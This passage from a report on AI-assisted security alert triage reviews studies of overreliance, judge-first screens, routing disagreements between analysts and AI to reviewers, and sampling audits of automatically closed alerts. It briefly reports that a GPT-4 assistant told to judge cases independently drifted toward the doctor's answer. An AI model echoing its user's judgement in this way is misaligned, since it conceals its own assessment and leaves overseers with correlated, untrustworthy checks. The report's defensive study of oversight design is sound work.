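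Buçinca and colleagues compared working without AI, two ordinary ways of showing the AI's suggestion with an explanation, and three forcing designs. One of the ordinary designs also showed a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. In the first forcing design, people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then update their answer. In the second, they had to click to see the suggestion, and in the third, they waited 30 seconds for it. The researchers recruited 260 people online and analyzed data from 199. Most of those excluded had repeatedly picked ingredients that were not on the plate.

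| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: person chose correctly | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: person followed the AI | – | 64% | 48% |
| All questions: person chose correctly | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing cut the overreliance rate by 16 percentage points, but when the AI's suggestion was wrong, people in the forcing designs still did much worse than people with no AI. Wrong suggestions lowered the ordinary groups' accuracy by 41 points, and forcing recovered less than half of that loss.

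Forcing also barely changed accuracy across all questions, which rose by one point. A quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, so the 19-point improvement on those questions would have raised overall accuracy by nearly 5 points by itself. The published averages imply that forcing made people less accurate when the AI was right: they chose correctly about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% with an immediate explanation. This estimate is rough, but it suggests the usual tradeoff, in which reducing overreliance increases underreliance.

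The experiment is weaker evidence for judging first than people often suppose, because the 27% and 48% figures pool all three forcing designs. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the designs, but only about 44 people tried each one, so the experiment could have missed quite large differences. If the judge-first group did resemble the average, its members must have had roughly 49% of these questions right before they saw the AI's wrong answer and 27% afterwards, so they would have abandoned nearly half of their correct answers.

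The effect also depended on how much of the task was counted. On the complete task, which included choosing the best replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Buçinca and colleagues also concluded that forcing mostly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait known as need for cognition. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites this finding as a reason to consider the trait when studying AI support. The data are less clear. When the AI was wrong, correct choices of ingredient rose from 8% to 29% among people high in the trait and from 9% to 26% among people low in it, nearly the same gain. The difference appears in the complete task, which very few people in either group got right. This result is not a good basis for a SOC manager to decide which analysts get the judge-first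 screen.

### Experts who judged first and then refused to budge

Triage is more like the task in *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022). In that study, 19 veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings each one showed. Only about 7% of the possible findings were present, so most of the correct answers were "absent", much as most alerts are benign. The AI was 94% accurate. Eleven radiologists saw its output together with the X-ray, while the other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before they could see it.

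When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag immediately agreed with it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who judged first. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is modest and statistically significant only by a lenient standard (p = 0.07, one-sided). It came almost entirely from less serious findings, where agreement was 76% and 65%. For critical findings, which need immediate care, agreement was 67% and 65%, perhaps because the radiologists examined those carefully whatever the AI showed them. Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the results, so it is only suggestive. If the pattern holds in a SOC, judging first would have the least effect on the most serious alerts.

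Accuracy was 91% with immediate flags and 90% with judging first. For the findings on which radiologists could be expected to agree, and where the correct answer is therefore most reliable, Fogliato and colleagues also reported accuracy separately for right and wrong AI output. Their figures convert directly into the two reliance rates:

| | AI output shown at once | Radiologist judged first |
|---|---|---|
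| Overreliance rate | 38% | 34% |
| Underreliance rate | 4% | 6% |
| Sum | 42 | 40 |

Judging first lowered one rate and raised the other. The sum barely moved, and with 19 participants a difference of two points means nothing.

Surprisingly, the judge-first radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the AI's, and only about 5% of those that disagreed with it. The AI was more accurate than they were, so many of the remaining disagreements were their own errors. It seems that committing to an answer can replace anchoring on the AI with anchoring on oneself. The judge-first group rated the AI helpful on 17% of the X-rays, compared with 36% in the other group, though with so few participants that difference could be due to chance.

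Judging X-rays before seeing the AI's flags did not clearly slow radiologists down. The median time per X-ray was 152 seconds with judging first and 139 with immediate flags, while the averages were 189 and 191. This may not carry over to a SOC. A radiologist has to look at the X-ray in either workflow, but an analyst who sees a benign verdict can close the alert without opening the logs, which judging first would prevent.

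### Doctors who did change their minds

Two recent randomised trials tested doctors who worked with language models, and one directly compared using the AI before and after making a judgement. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American doctors difficult written cases and a customised GPT-4. One group could use the AI from the start. The other group wrote their answers with ordinary reference sources, then pasted them into the AI, which gave its own assessment and summarised where the two agreed and differed. Graders scored the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing which group they came from.

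Doctors who started with the AI averaged 85%, and those who answered first averaged 82%, a difference that could be due to chance (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which would decide a patient's treatment, the AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points. Answering first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for starting with the AI. When the researchers excluded doctors who had not followed the instructions, answering first took 723 seconds.

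The clinician-first group averaged 75% before seeing the AI's answers and gained about 7 points after seeing them. On treatment decisions, their scores rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. These doctors were much more willing to revise than the radiologists, possibly because the AI's summary addressed each point of disagreement and they were told to revise or retain every answer. Adding a diagnosis to a written list is also easier than reversing a yes-or-no answer.

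However, this trial cannot show whether judging first protects against bad advice. The AI working alone scored 87% (the abstract gives 90%), so deferring to it was usually a good idea, and Everett and colleagues did not plant any errors. A SOC whose AI is more accurate than its analysts might take the result as a warning that judging first can reduce accuracy.

The other trial, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, compared kidney cases worked with and without AI. Clinicians with AI help listed the correct diagnosis among their top three 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% without. They rarely changed a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's suggestions. But the model alone reached 77.1%, so clinicians must have passed over a lot of its correct advice.

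### What matters is how people revise

Experts revised almost nothing in one study and a good deal in another, so the effect of judging first depends on what happens after they see the AI's verdict. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) examines that stage most closely. All 400 participants answered every question alone before seeing advice from a language model, so the experiment cannot show what judging first adds, but it does show how much overreliance can remain.

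One task used hard logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test, and half of the advice was wrong. Bo and colleagues looked only at cases where the participant's first answer differed from the advice. With ordinary advice, people switched to a correct suggestion 66% of the time and to a wrong one 56% of the time. Their narrow overreliance rate was therefore 56% and their underreliance rate 34%. These add up to 90%, not far below the 100% that blind acceptance would produce.

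Bo and colleagues then tried three additions to the advice:

| Advice after the first answer | Switched to wrong advice | Ignored correct advice | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 56% | 34% | 90 |
| With a reminder to verify it | 44% | 29% | 73 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% | 86 |
| With the answer implied but not stated | 37% | 42% | 79 |

All three reduced overreliance, but highlighting and implied answers also seemed to make people ignore more correct advice. Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between overreliance and underreliance, and it did not do so on the other task, estimating the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. Bo and colleagues concluded that such additions generally fail to improve appropriate reliance. People also took much longer to process implied answers, because they had to work out the recommendation themselves.

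Confidence ratings were not much help either. On the reasoning questions, people's confidence rose more when they had made the wrong choice about whether to follow the advice than when they had made the right one. A SOC that records confidence should therefore give more weight to the rating analysts make before they see the AI's verdict.

A small calculation shows how much the revision step matters. Let *p* be the chance that an analyst's first judgement correctly differs from a wrong verdict, and *r* the chance that it wrongly differs from a right one. After the reveal, the analyst gives way to a wrong verdict with probability *s* and to a right one with probability *q*. If analysts revise only when they disagree with the AI, then

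overreliance rate = (1 − p) + p × s

underreliance rate = r × (1 − q).

In the Microsoft trial's Control group, *p* is 0.83 and *r* is 0.35 for benign verdicts. The table combines these values with different revision habits.

| Behaviour | Overreliance | Underreliance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges first, never revises | 17% | 35% | 52 |
| Judges first, revises 5% of disagreements, like the radiologists | 21% | 33% | 54 |
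| Judges first, revises like Bo and colleagues' participants given ordinary advice | 63% | 12% | 75 |
| Sees the verdict from the start (Microsoft's Aware group) | 46% | 14% | 60 |

These rates come from different people doing different tasks, so the table is an illustration, not a forecast. But it shows that judging first could cut overreliance by more than half or increase it, compared with showing the verdict immediately.

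Revealing the AI's verdict lowers the sum only if 0.35 × *q* is larger than 0.83 × *s*, so analysts must be about 2.4 times as likely to switch to a right verdict as to a wrong one. Participants given ordinary advice on the reasoning questions were 1.17 times as likely to do so, and those who got the reminder were 1.62 times as likely. The sum weights both error rates equally, and a SOC swamped by false alarms may accept a worse sum to reduce them. Still, if analysts cannot tell when to switch, showing them the verdict undoes much of the benefit of hiding it at first.

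### Forcing that made no difference

Some experiments have found no benefit from forcing. Vejandla and colleagues (2026, *Scientific Reports*) studied 373 people who made decisions about the risk of violence in mental health emergencies, with biased advice from an AI. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues' summary, three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias introduced by the AI's recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. This task is closer to alert triage than choosing ingredients is, because the evidence is ambiguous and mistakes in both directions are serious.

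Poonsiriwong and colleagues ran an experiment with 150 people who used a chatbot that tried to steer their choices. Without a warning, participants went along with the steering 72% of the time. A plain warning at the right moment reduced this to 54%. When the warning also required a written response, the rate was 63%, not significantly different from either of the other two. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI's plan for a writing task. A forcing question that asked them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance without making the work feel harder. Adding another question, about what would happen if a step changed, may have removed the benefit.

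Neither experiment tested judging first, but both suggest that a more demanding step does not automatically give more protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a well-calibrated doctor as one who forms hypotheses before consulting the AI. The review presents this as a conceptual framework, not a demonstrated effect, which fairly describes the evidence.

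### How the verdict leaks out early

All of this assumes that the verdict is really hidden, but SOC software can reveal it in many ways, most obviously through colour. In the X-ray study, a red triangle appeared beside a finding when the AI's confidence reached 60%. Radiologists who saw the triangles from the start reported 20% of findings just below that threshold and 48% of those just above it, although the AI's confidence differed by only a few points. Those who judged first reported 25% and 40%. They saw the triangles late and seldom revised anything, so part of the jump in the other group probably reflects real differences between the X-rays. The rest of that jump suggests that a small coloured mark can influence an expert about as much as a written verdict.

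The absence of an AI mark can also influence people's judgment. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers examined mammograms with and without AI prompts. Their median sensitivity to cancers that the AI had failed to mark fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. If a SOC tags only the alerts that the AI classifies as malicious, analysts can infer a benign verdict from the absence of a tag.

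Queue order can also reveal the AI's verdict. Bono's Aware queue put the emails that the AI classified as malicious at the top, so an analyst who noticed the pattern could have inferred the verdict from an email's position. Random order would prevent this, but urgent alerts would wait behind trivial ones. A compromise is to sort alerts into broad levels of urgency based on the detection rule that produced them, without using the AI's verdict, and shuffle them within each level.

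The evidence itself can also reveal the verdict. Most of the common agent designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested retrieved fewer records for the alerts they closed, so an analyst might unconsciously learn that a short evidence page means "benign". A fixed set of searches for each alert type would help, with the agent's extra findings shown only after the analyst has judged the alert. Severity scores, the name of the assigned response procedure and any note that the AI has already isolated a machine have to stay hidden until then for the same reason.

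The human's judgement can also influence the AI's. Everett and colleagues instructed their AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it did not always do so, and that its opinion drifted towards the doctor's. A SOC can avoid this by having the agent store its verdict before the analyst opens the alert, and by never giving the agent the analyst's first judgement. Otherwise, if an analyst wrongly calls an attack benign, the agent may repeat the mistake.

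### What there is from security

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned SOC analysts to judge alerts before or after seeing an AI's verdict. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports more broadly that few studies have tested how the design of confidence displays and similar signals affects analysts' decisions.

The closest study, *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025), logged how often people changed their first judgement of an alert after reading the AI's explanation. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each handled 16 simulated alerts, four with each style of explanation.

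| Explanation | Changed first judgement | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 12% | 65% |
| Written reasons | 18% | 71% |
| "What would change the verdict" | 19% | 78% |
| Confidence display with optional reasons | 23% | 82% |

The styles that led to more changes also led to more correct decisions, so people seem to have revised in the right direction more often than not. These security workers and students were also more willing to revise than the radiologists. The two figures are not strictly comparable, though, because Rajhans counted changes across all alerts, not just those where people disagreed with the AI.

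The study does not establish whether judging first reduces overreliance, because it had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer first and did not report what happened when the AI was wrong. Rajhans also does not specify whether the AI's recommendation was already on the screen when people formed their first judgement. If it was, the workflow was not judge-first. With 24 participants and 96 alerts for each style, the difference between 12% and 23% is about ten judgements. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, advises caution about the small sample and recommends larger studies in real SOCs.

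### What independent judgement costs

The staffing needed depends on how long an analyst takes per alert, which varies widely between SOCs. Participants in Rajhans's simulation took about 20 seconds, but they had the relevant facts in front of them and no logs to search. The table covers three assumed times per alert for the SOC with 10,000 alerts a week, assuming each analyst spends 30 hours a week on triage.

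| Minutes per alert | All 10,000 alerts | A 5% subset (500 alerts) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 333 hours, 11 analysts | 17 hours, 0.6 of an analyst |
| 5 | 833 hours, 28 analysts | 42 hours, 1.4 analysts |
| 10 | 1,667 hours, 56 analysts | 83 hours, 2.8 analysts |

At five minutes per alert, judging every alert before seeing the AI's verdict would take 28 full-time analysts, which few organisations could justify for triage alone. How much of that time is extra depends on what the SOC already does. If analysts now review every alert with the verdict on screen, the added time may be fairly small. Microsoft's Control group took about 13% longer to work through its queue than the Aware group, and the doctors who answered first took 9% longer than those who started with the AI. If the AI now closes benign alerts by itself, almost all of the time in the table would be extra.

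Analysts have time to judge 5% of alerts before seeing the AI's verdict, but the benefit depends on which alerts they judge. The AI misses ten attacks a week in the example, so a random 5% would contain one of them every other week on average. If analysts caught 83% of those, like Microsoft's Control group, and stood by their judgement, they would spend about 100 hours for each attack caught. If the SOC could instead choose 500 alerts that contained half of the missed attacks, that would fall to about 10 hours. Buçinca and colleagues suggest something similar, using forcing only in the small fraction of cases where a model predicts that it will improve the decision. Fogliato and colleagues suggest choosing the workflow according to the AI's confidence. But nobody has shown that a SOC can pick out missed attacks that well, and an attacker who imitates routine activity will try to produce alerts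 that the AI is confident about.

The staffing figures also leave out false alarms. If analysts raised them as often as Microsoft's Control group did, they would disagree with about 3,150 of the AI's 9,000 benign verdicts each week, and only about eight of those disagreements would involve real attacks. Even the random 5% subset would produce nearly 160 disagreements a week, and in most weeks none would involve a real attack.

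## What should happen when the analyst and the AI disagree?

Analysts who judge alerts without seeing the AI's verdict will often disagree with it, mostly about harmless alerts. The simplest response is to let the analyst overrule the AI. That corrects some of the AI's mistakes, but it also lets an analyst dismiss a real attack that the AI correctly flagged. Disagreement routing instead sends the decision to another reviewer.

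### From two judgements to one decision

Take the sign-in from an unfamiliar country again.

1. The AI agent stores its verdict, say benign, before anyone opens the alert.
2. The analyst examines the evidence and records a judgement of malicious without seeing the verdict.
3. The system compares the two, finds a conflict and keeps the alert open.
4. A further reviewer, usually from tier 2, examines the alert and makes the closing decision.
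5. If the truth comes out later, for example because the employee confirms a trip abroad, someone records whose judgement was right.

Step 3 needs a rule for uncertain verdicts. If they all count as conflicts, the reviewer gets every alert the AI found hard. If none do, the analyst settles those alerts without a check. A possible compromise is:

| AI verdict | Analyst says benign | Analyst says malicious |
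|---|---|---|
| Benign | Close | Further reviewer |
| Malicious | Further reviewer | Investigate as an incident |
| Uncertain | Close if the analyst can name evidence of a harmless cause, otherwise further reviewer | Investigate as an incident |

A SOC could handle cases where the analyst and the AI are both unsure the same way it handles disagreements. In *A2C* (2024), a framework for human-AI teams, the AI abstains on ambiguous cases and passes them to an expert. If the expert is also uncertain, the two explore the case together.

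In step 4, a reviewer who sees both earlier judgements also sees the reasons for them, such as the analyst's knowledge that the employee is at a conference. But the reviewer may then anchor on one of the judgements. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (Baek, Oh and colleagues, 2026) suggests that every reader record an independent judgement first, and that the system reveal the others only for disputed cases. If the system also logs when readers change their minds, the team can check whether the discussion helped.

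Step 5 is easy to get wrong. In *Inside Elastic's agentic SOC*, the software company Elastic describes recording the AI's verdict and the analyst's reason for closing each case, so that a dashboard can find every mismatch. Analysts can also mark the AI as incorrect and explain why. But Elastic instructs its agents to treat the analyst's reason as the truth. So when the AI is right and the analyst is wrong, the case counts as an AI error, and the agents use it as a lesson the next time the same detection rule fires.

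### Mistakes that the analyst and the AI share

If the analyst and the AI both call an attack benign, there is no disagreement to route. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the shares of attacks that the AI and the analyst miss, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. Then

P(both miss) = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

Suppose the AI misses 10% of attacks and the analyst misses 20%. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same 2% of attacks. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises that to about 5.6%. In the ten-thousand-alert example, the AI misses ten attacks a week. An analyst whose errors are independent would dispute eight of those verdicts, but at a correlation of 0.3 the analyst would dispute only between four and five. At a correlation of 0.67, the highest possible with these miss rates, the analyst would dispute none of them.

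The analyst's and the AI's errors become correlated when both rely on the same incomplete evidence, or when an attacker's disguise fools both. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* reports that analysts relied on knowledge of their own organisation that was not in the tools. Analysts with such knowledge should be less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes.

Showing the AI's verdict first also correlates the analyst's errors with the AI's. In the Microsoft phishing trial, analysts caught 83% of the attacks the AI missed when they worked without the verdict and 54% when they saw it, so showing the verdict removed about a third of the useful disagreements. For an AI that misses a tenth of attacks, these rates imply an error correlation of about zero without the verdict and 0.28 with it, though the zero is partly an artefact of the trial's simulated AI errors.

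### How good does the reviewer have to be?

The 2% figure assumes a reviewer who settles every dispute correctly. The table shows what happens when the reviewer is less reliable and makes errors independently of the analyst and the AI.

| Who decides | Attacks missed, independent errors | Attacks missed, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst alone | 20% | 20% |
| AI alone | 10% | 10% |
| Reviewer who misses 20% of disputed attacks | 7.2% | 9.4% |
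| Reviewer who misses 5% | 3.3% | 6.5% |
| Reviewer who is always right | 2% | 5.6% |

Sending disagreements to a second reviewer is much safer than letting the analyst overrule the AI. But if the reviewer is no better than the analyst and their errors are correlated, it is hardly better than using the AI alone. The analyst disputes many alerts that the AI correctly flagged as attacks, and the reviewer then wrongly closes a fifth of them. A SOC therefore needs a reviewer who is more skilled than the analyst or has more time and evidence.

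Sending every alert to a person has a similar problem, because analysts can dismiss real attacks. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a system that detects 98.4% of attacks and an analyst who recognises 90% of the attacks they review. As the share of alerts the analyst can review rises from 12% to 100%, the probability that a false alarm leads to action falls from 12.6% to 0.7%, but detection also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%. The analyst in this model can only dismiss alerts or let them through, so reviewing more alerts loses more attacks. These results are calculated from assumed accuracy rates, and no analysts took part. If a second, independent analyst of equal accuracy had to confirm each dismissal, detection under full review would be about 97.4%.

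### Eye scans and the errors that arbitration missed

Baek and colleagues provide data on shared errors from eye screening. Three retina specialists had separately labelled 6,904 photographs for age-related macular degeneration (AMD), diabetic retinopathy and retinal vein occlusion, without seeing any AI output. The researchers used these labels to work out what would have happened if the AI and one specialist had read each photograph and another specialist had settled disagreements. Because the arbitrator had also labelled the photographs independently, the result was a majority vote of three.

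This needed 1.02 to 1.11 human readings per photograph, compared with 2.00 to 2.10 when two specialists read every one. For retinopathy and vein occlusion, accuracy did not differ significantly between the two arrangements. But arbitration corrected the AI's false alarms far more reliably than its misses:

| Disease | AI false alarms corrected | AI misses corrected |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | 64–94% of 358 | 3–30% of 67 |
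| Diabetic retinopathy | 90–97% of 72 | 46–54% of 37 |
| Retinal vein occlusion | 99.6–100% of 492 | 0 or 1 of 2 |

Both specialists had to find the disease to correct an AI miss, whereas a false alarm stood only if at least one of them agreed with it. The cases the AI missed were also harder for people. The study's agreement figures imply that any two specialists both recognised at least three quarters of all retinopathy cases, but only about half of those the AI missed.

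The choice of specialists mattered most for AMD. One specialist labelled only 7.8% of photographs as showing the disease, but the final diagnosis was positive in 14.2%, so that specialist must have missed at least 45% of cases. The workflow found between 84% and 95% of AMD cases, depending on which two specialists were combined with the AI. SOC reviewers who are inclined to close alerts will often outvote an AI that is right.

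Two of the four authors work for VUNO, the company that makes the AI. The study probably also understates shared errors, because the diagnoses it treated as correct came from the same three specialists. A senior colleague settled only the disputes that remained after discussion, so if all three overlooked a diseased eye, it counted as healthy.

### How many disagreements can a SOC afford?

If analysts judge the example's 9,000 benign verdicts independently, with the 35% false-alarm rate of the phishing trial's Control group, they will disagree with the AI about 3,150 times a week. The table shows how much time the further reviewer would need to settle these disagreements at ten minutes each, and how much at lower false-alarm rates.

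| Analysts' false-alarm rate | Disagreements a week | Real attacks among them | Reviewer hours a week | Reviewer hours per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | about 3,150 | 8 | 526 | 66 |
| 5% | about 460 | 8 | 76 | 10 |
| 1% | about 100 | 8 | 16 | 2 |

At 35%, the SOC would need more than 17 full-time reviewers, and each would see one real attack in nearly 400 disagreements. At 5%, two or three reviewers would be enough. Analysts who raise fewer false alarms may also catch fewer attacks, but even if only four of the ten attacks reached the reviewers at 5%, they would spend 19 hours per attack, far less than the 66 hours at 35%.

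Showing the verdict first would also reduce the reviewers' load. At the Aware group's rates, about 1,260 disagreements would contain five attacks, or roughly 39 reviewer hours per attack. A SOC short of reviewers might reasonably accept this, as long as it knows it would miss three of the eight attacks it could have caught.

These figures exclude the first judgements, which would occupy another 25 analysts at five minutes per alert. Reducing false alarms cannot lower that workload. Routing disagreements over benign verdicts is therefore practical mainly where analysts already examine those alerts, or for a small group of alerts where a miss would be very damaging, such as those involving administrator accounts.

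Reviewing disagreements over malicious verdicts catches far more attacks per hour. Analysts usually review the 1,000 malicious verdicts anyway. At the Control group's rates, they would want to close about 490 of them, including 16 of the 90 attacks. Reviewing these 490 disagreements would take about five hours per attack caught, and it would catch twice as many attacks as reviewing all 3,150 disputes over benign verdicts. The estimate is rough, because the trial had only five wrong malicious verdicts, but the difference is large. However, these reviews would catch only attacks that the analyst would have missed, so they would not help with attacks that the AI missed.

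### A second look at mammograms

Radiologists in German breast screening have tried this less demanding kind of routing on a large scale. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently, and if either suspected cancer, they discussed the case with a head radiologist in a consensus conference. Radiologists could choose, case by case, whether to use viewing software with AI. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women whose mammograms were read by at least one radiologist using that software.

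The software tagged the least suspicious examinations, more than half of the total, as "normal". For the most suspicious 1.5%, the radiologist read the images first, and if they called the examination unsuspicious, the software displayed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider. It showed no assessment for the rest, so radiologists judged the uncertain cases on their own.

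In the AI group, 3,959 examinations met the safety net's threshold. Radiologists had called 2,233 of these unsuspicious, which triggered the prompt. They accepted 1,077 prompts, which led to 541 recalls for further tests and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the other radiologist might have caught some of them. Finding out how many of the 1,156 rejected prompts were right will take two to three years of follow-up.

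The radiologists accepted 48% of the prompts, whereas the veterinary radiologists who made their diagnoses before seeing the AI's changed only about 5% of those that differed. The German prompts may have been more persuasive because they were rare, marked a location and appeared only when the AI's confidence was high.

The study also recorded disagreements in the other direction, when the AI tagged an examination as normal but a radiologist suspected cancer.

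| Disagreement in the AI group | Cases | Cancers found | Cases per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI highly suspicious, radiologist not | 2,233 | 204 | 11 |
| AI "normal", but the case went to a conference | 8,032 | 20 | 402 |

The second ratio happens to be close to the one attack in nearly 400 disagreements from the SOC example. In both examples, most objections are wrong because harmful cases are rare and a fairly accurate AI has called the case harmless.

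Overall, the AI group's cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in the control group, with no increase in recalls. But the study was not randomised, and the "normal" tag made the groups harder to compare. Radiologists could see the tag in the worklist before choosing their software. Some read the tagged examinations with the AI viewer, then switched to their usual one for the rest, for practical reasons such as the AI viewer's lack of a zoom function for part of the study. This left the control group with a larger share of suspicious cases, so the researchers had to change their analysis plan and reweight the data. Before reweighting, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0.

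A SOC would have the same problem if analysts could see verdicts in the queue and choose their own alerts. Analysts who took easy alerts would appear to agree with the AI more often and work faster. Assigning alerts automatically and hiding the verdicts would prevent this.

The tag may also have made radiologists less alert to cancers that the AI missed. Among examinations the AI classified as normal, radiologists found 13 cancers per 100,000 in the AI group and 23 in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues do not make this comparison, and it is weak evidence because it rests on only 45 cancers and the radiologists chose their own cases. Cases went to a conference about equally often in both groups.

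### Asking another AI to object

A second AI is far cheaper than another human reviewer. In the system that Tsegai and colleagues built, one agent challenges another's proposed verdict and a judge decides. It costs about $0.11 per alert, or roughly $1,100 a week for 10,000 alerts. However, in all 31 cases where the judge overturned the proposed verdict, the alert was a false alarm, so the challenge did not catch any attacks that the investigating agent had proposed to dismiss.

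A smaller test, with 300 alerts, supports the same conclusion. The investigating agent alone found 92.6% of attacks. Adding the challenger and the judge didn't change that figure, but it raised the share of escalated alerts that were attacks from 90.9% to 98.0%. So the system's low miss rate seems to come mainly from how the investigating agent searches for evidence. The challenge saves analysts time, but there is little evidence that it catches attacks the investigating agent missed.

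AI systems also share mistakes. The five common designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested all missed the same 26 of 225 attack alerts. If their errors had been independent, all five would have missed only about nine of the same alerts. All five used the same language model and search tools. Still, each caught some attacks that others missed. Together, the five flagged 88% of the attacks, while the best single design flagged 60%. Escalating an alert whenever any of the five flagged it would also have sent analysts 143 of the 1,022 harmless alerts.

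In a further test on a different attack scenario, the new system missed one attack because the investigating agent searched for a web address that appeared only once in the logs. The search returned only the original alert, and the challenger and the judge accepted the incomplete evidence. The challenger could only ask for more evidence, and it might have done better if it had been able to run its own searches.

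Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes a similar arrangement in daily use, for software vulnerability reports from outside researchers. A reviewing AI forms its own assessment before it sees the first AI's analysis. If it fundamentally disagrees, the system stops and gives a security engineer both views. Processing a typical report costs about $2, and the system matched human decisions on 85% of 764 past reports. Elastic does not report how much of that agreement is due to the reviewing AI, or how often the reviewing AI was right when it objected. An engineer makes the final decision on every report, so a human can still catch an error that both AIs make. Most SOCs that use a second AI would do so to avoid paying for human review of every case.

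### Teaching the AI when to ask

Disagreement routing requires both the analyst and the AI to judge every alert, while learning to defer requires only one judgement for most alerts because the AI learns which to settle itself and which to pass to a person. However, learning to defer cannot catch the AI's confident mistakes unless the AI has learned where its confidence is misplaced.

The main security study, *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025), used two public datasets of network attacks. An AI rated each alert's severity from normal to critical. A second model either accepted the rating or sent the alert to an analyst, then adjusted its policy using the analyst's answers. The simulation ran for 12 weeks at about 400 alerts an hour, with one analyst who had 48 minutes an hour for reviews.

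On one dataset, the number of harmful alerts that the system rated normal fell from about 3,000 with the AI alone to three. On the other dataset, deferrals to the analyst fell from 16 an hour to 10 as the model learned. But the dataset's answer key stood in for the analyst, so every deferred alert got the right answer. Jalalvand and colleagues acknowledge that real analysts make mistakes. Their system would repeat those mistakes, because it stores each answer and applies it to later matching alerts, with no way to revise it.

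The headline gain in accuracy for critical alerts, 60–67% on one dataset, is also less relevant to missed attacks than it sounds, because it measures the share of alerts rated critical that were truly critical. On that dataset, the AI alone misrated only 21 truly critical alerts, and the new system misrated none.

Other work has the same gap. The method in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) accounts for the different costs of misses and false alarms and for each analyst's capacity, but it was tested on fraud detection with teams of nine synthetic analysts. Ndichu and colleagues list an earlier system that chooses which security alerts to send to analysts, and it was also evaluated in simulation.

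*Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested real people, though on pictures of galaxies. It first showed that deferral models send people a disproportionate share of rare cases. Then 226 participants each classified 150 deferred images. Those whose images came mostly from one class were less accurate on that class than people with a balanced set, perhaps because a long run of identical answers made them doubt themselves. In a SOC, this could mean more false alarms from a reviewer who sees hundreds of harmless alerts in a row. Research on airport and cancer screening, which the paper also discusses, instead suggests that people miss targets more often when targets are rare. In both cases, accuracy depends on the mix of cases people see, so a simulated analyst with a fixed error rate is a poor substitute for a real one.

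*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) addresses two further problems a SOC would face. Deferring an alert has a greater downside when the analysts' queue is already long, and the model receives feedback late and only on the cases it defers. If it confidently closes an alert for a real attack, nobody corrects it, so it doesn't learn to defer the next one like it.

### What medicine can and cannot teach a SOC

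The German study supports asking people to reconsider when they are about to dismiss something that an AI rates as highly suspicious. This should also work in a SOC if the alerts that the AI rates most suspicious are usually malicious. The eye-screening results are a good reason to expect analysts and the AI to make some of the same errors, though how strongly their errors correlate will depend on the SOC's alerts, AI and analysts.

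The medical workflows also depend on conditions that most SOCs lack. German screening already paid for two readings of every mammogram, so the AI could prompt a second look without anyone paying for a new first reading. Tumours also don't adapt to the software, whereas an attacker can test a disguise against the same commercial AI that the SOC uses.

Doctors can also learn who was right. A biopsy settles many disputes within weeks, and most cancers that both readers miss eventually cause symptoms or appear at a later screening. A SOC can sometimes get an equally firm answer by phoning the employee or examining the laptop, and that effort is most worthwhile for disputed alerts. But it has no reason to check when the analyst and the AI agree that an alert is benign, so its records don't include the attacks they both miss.

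## What can random checks of automatically closed alerts reveal?

A SOC can estimate how often the AI wrongly closes alerts that nobody else sees by running a sampling audit, which checks a random share of the closed alerts for errors. This method measures common mistakes well but rare ones poorly, which is a problem for a SOC because missed attacks are rare.

### How an audit runs

Suppose the AI closes all 9,000 alerts that it calls benign each week in the ten-thousand-alert example.

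1. The team defines the batch, for example all the alerts that the AI closed between Monday and Sunday.
2. When the week is over, a program draws 450 of them at random, so nobody knows in advance which ones the reviewers will see.
3. A reviewer judges each alert from the evidence, then opens the AI's report and goes through a checklist. Did the searches cover the right machine? Does anything positively show that the activity was harmless?
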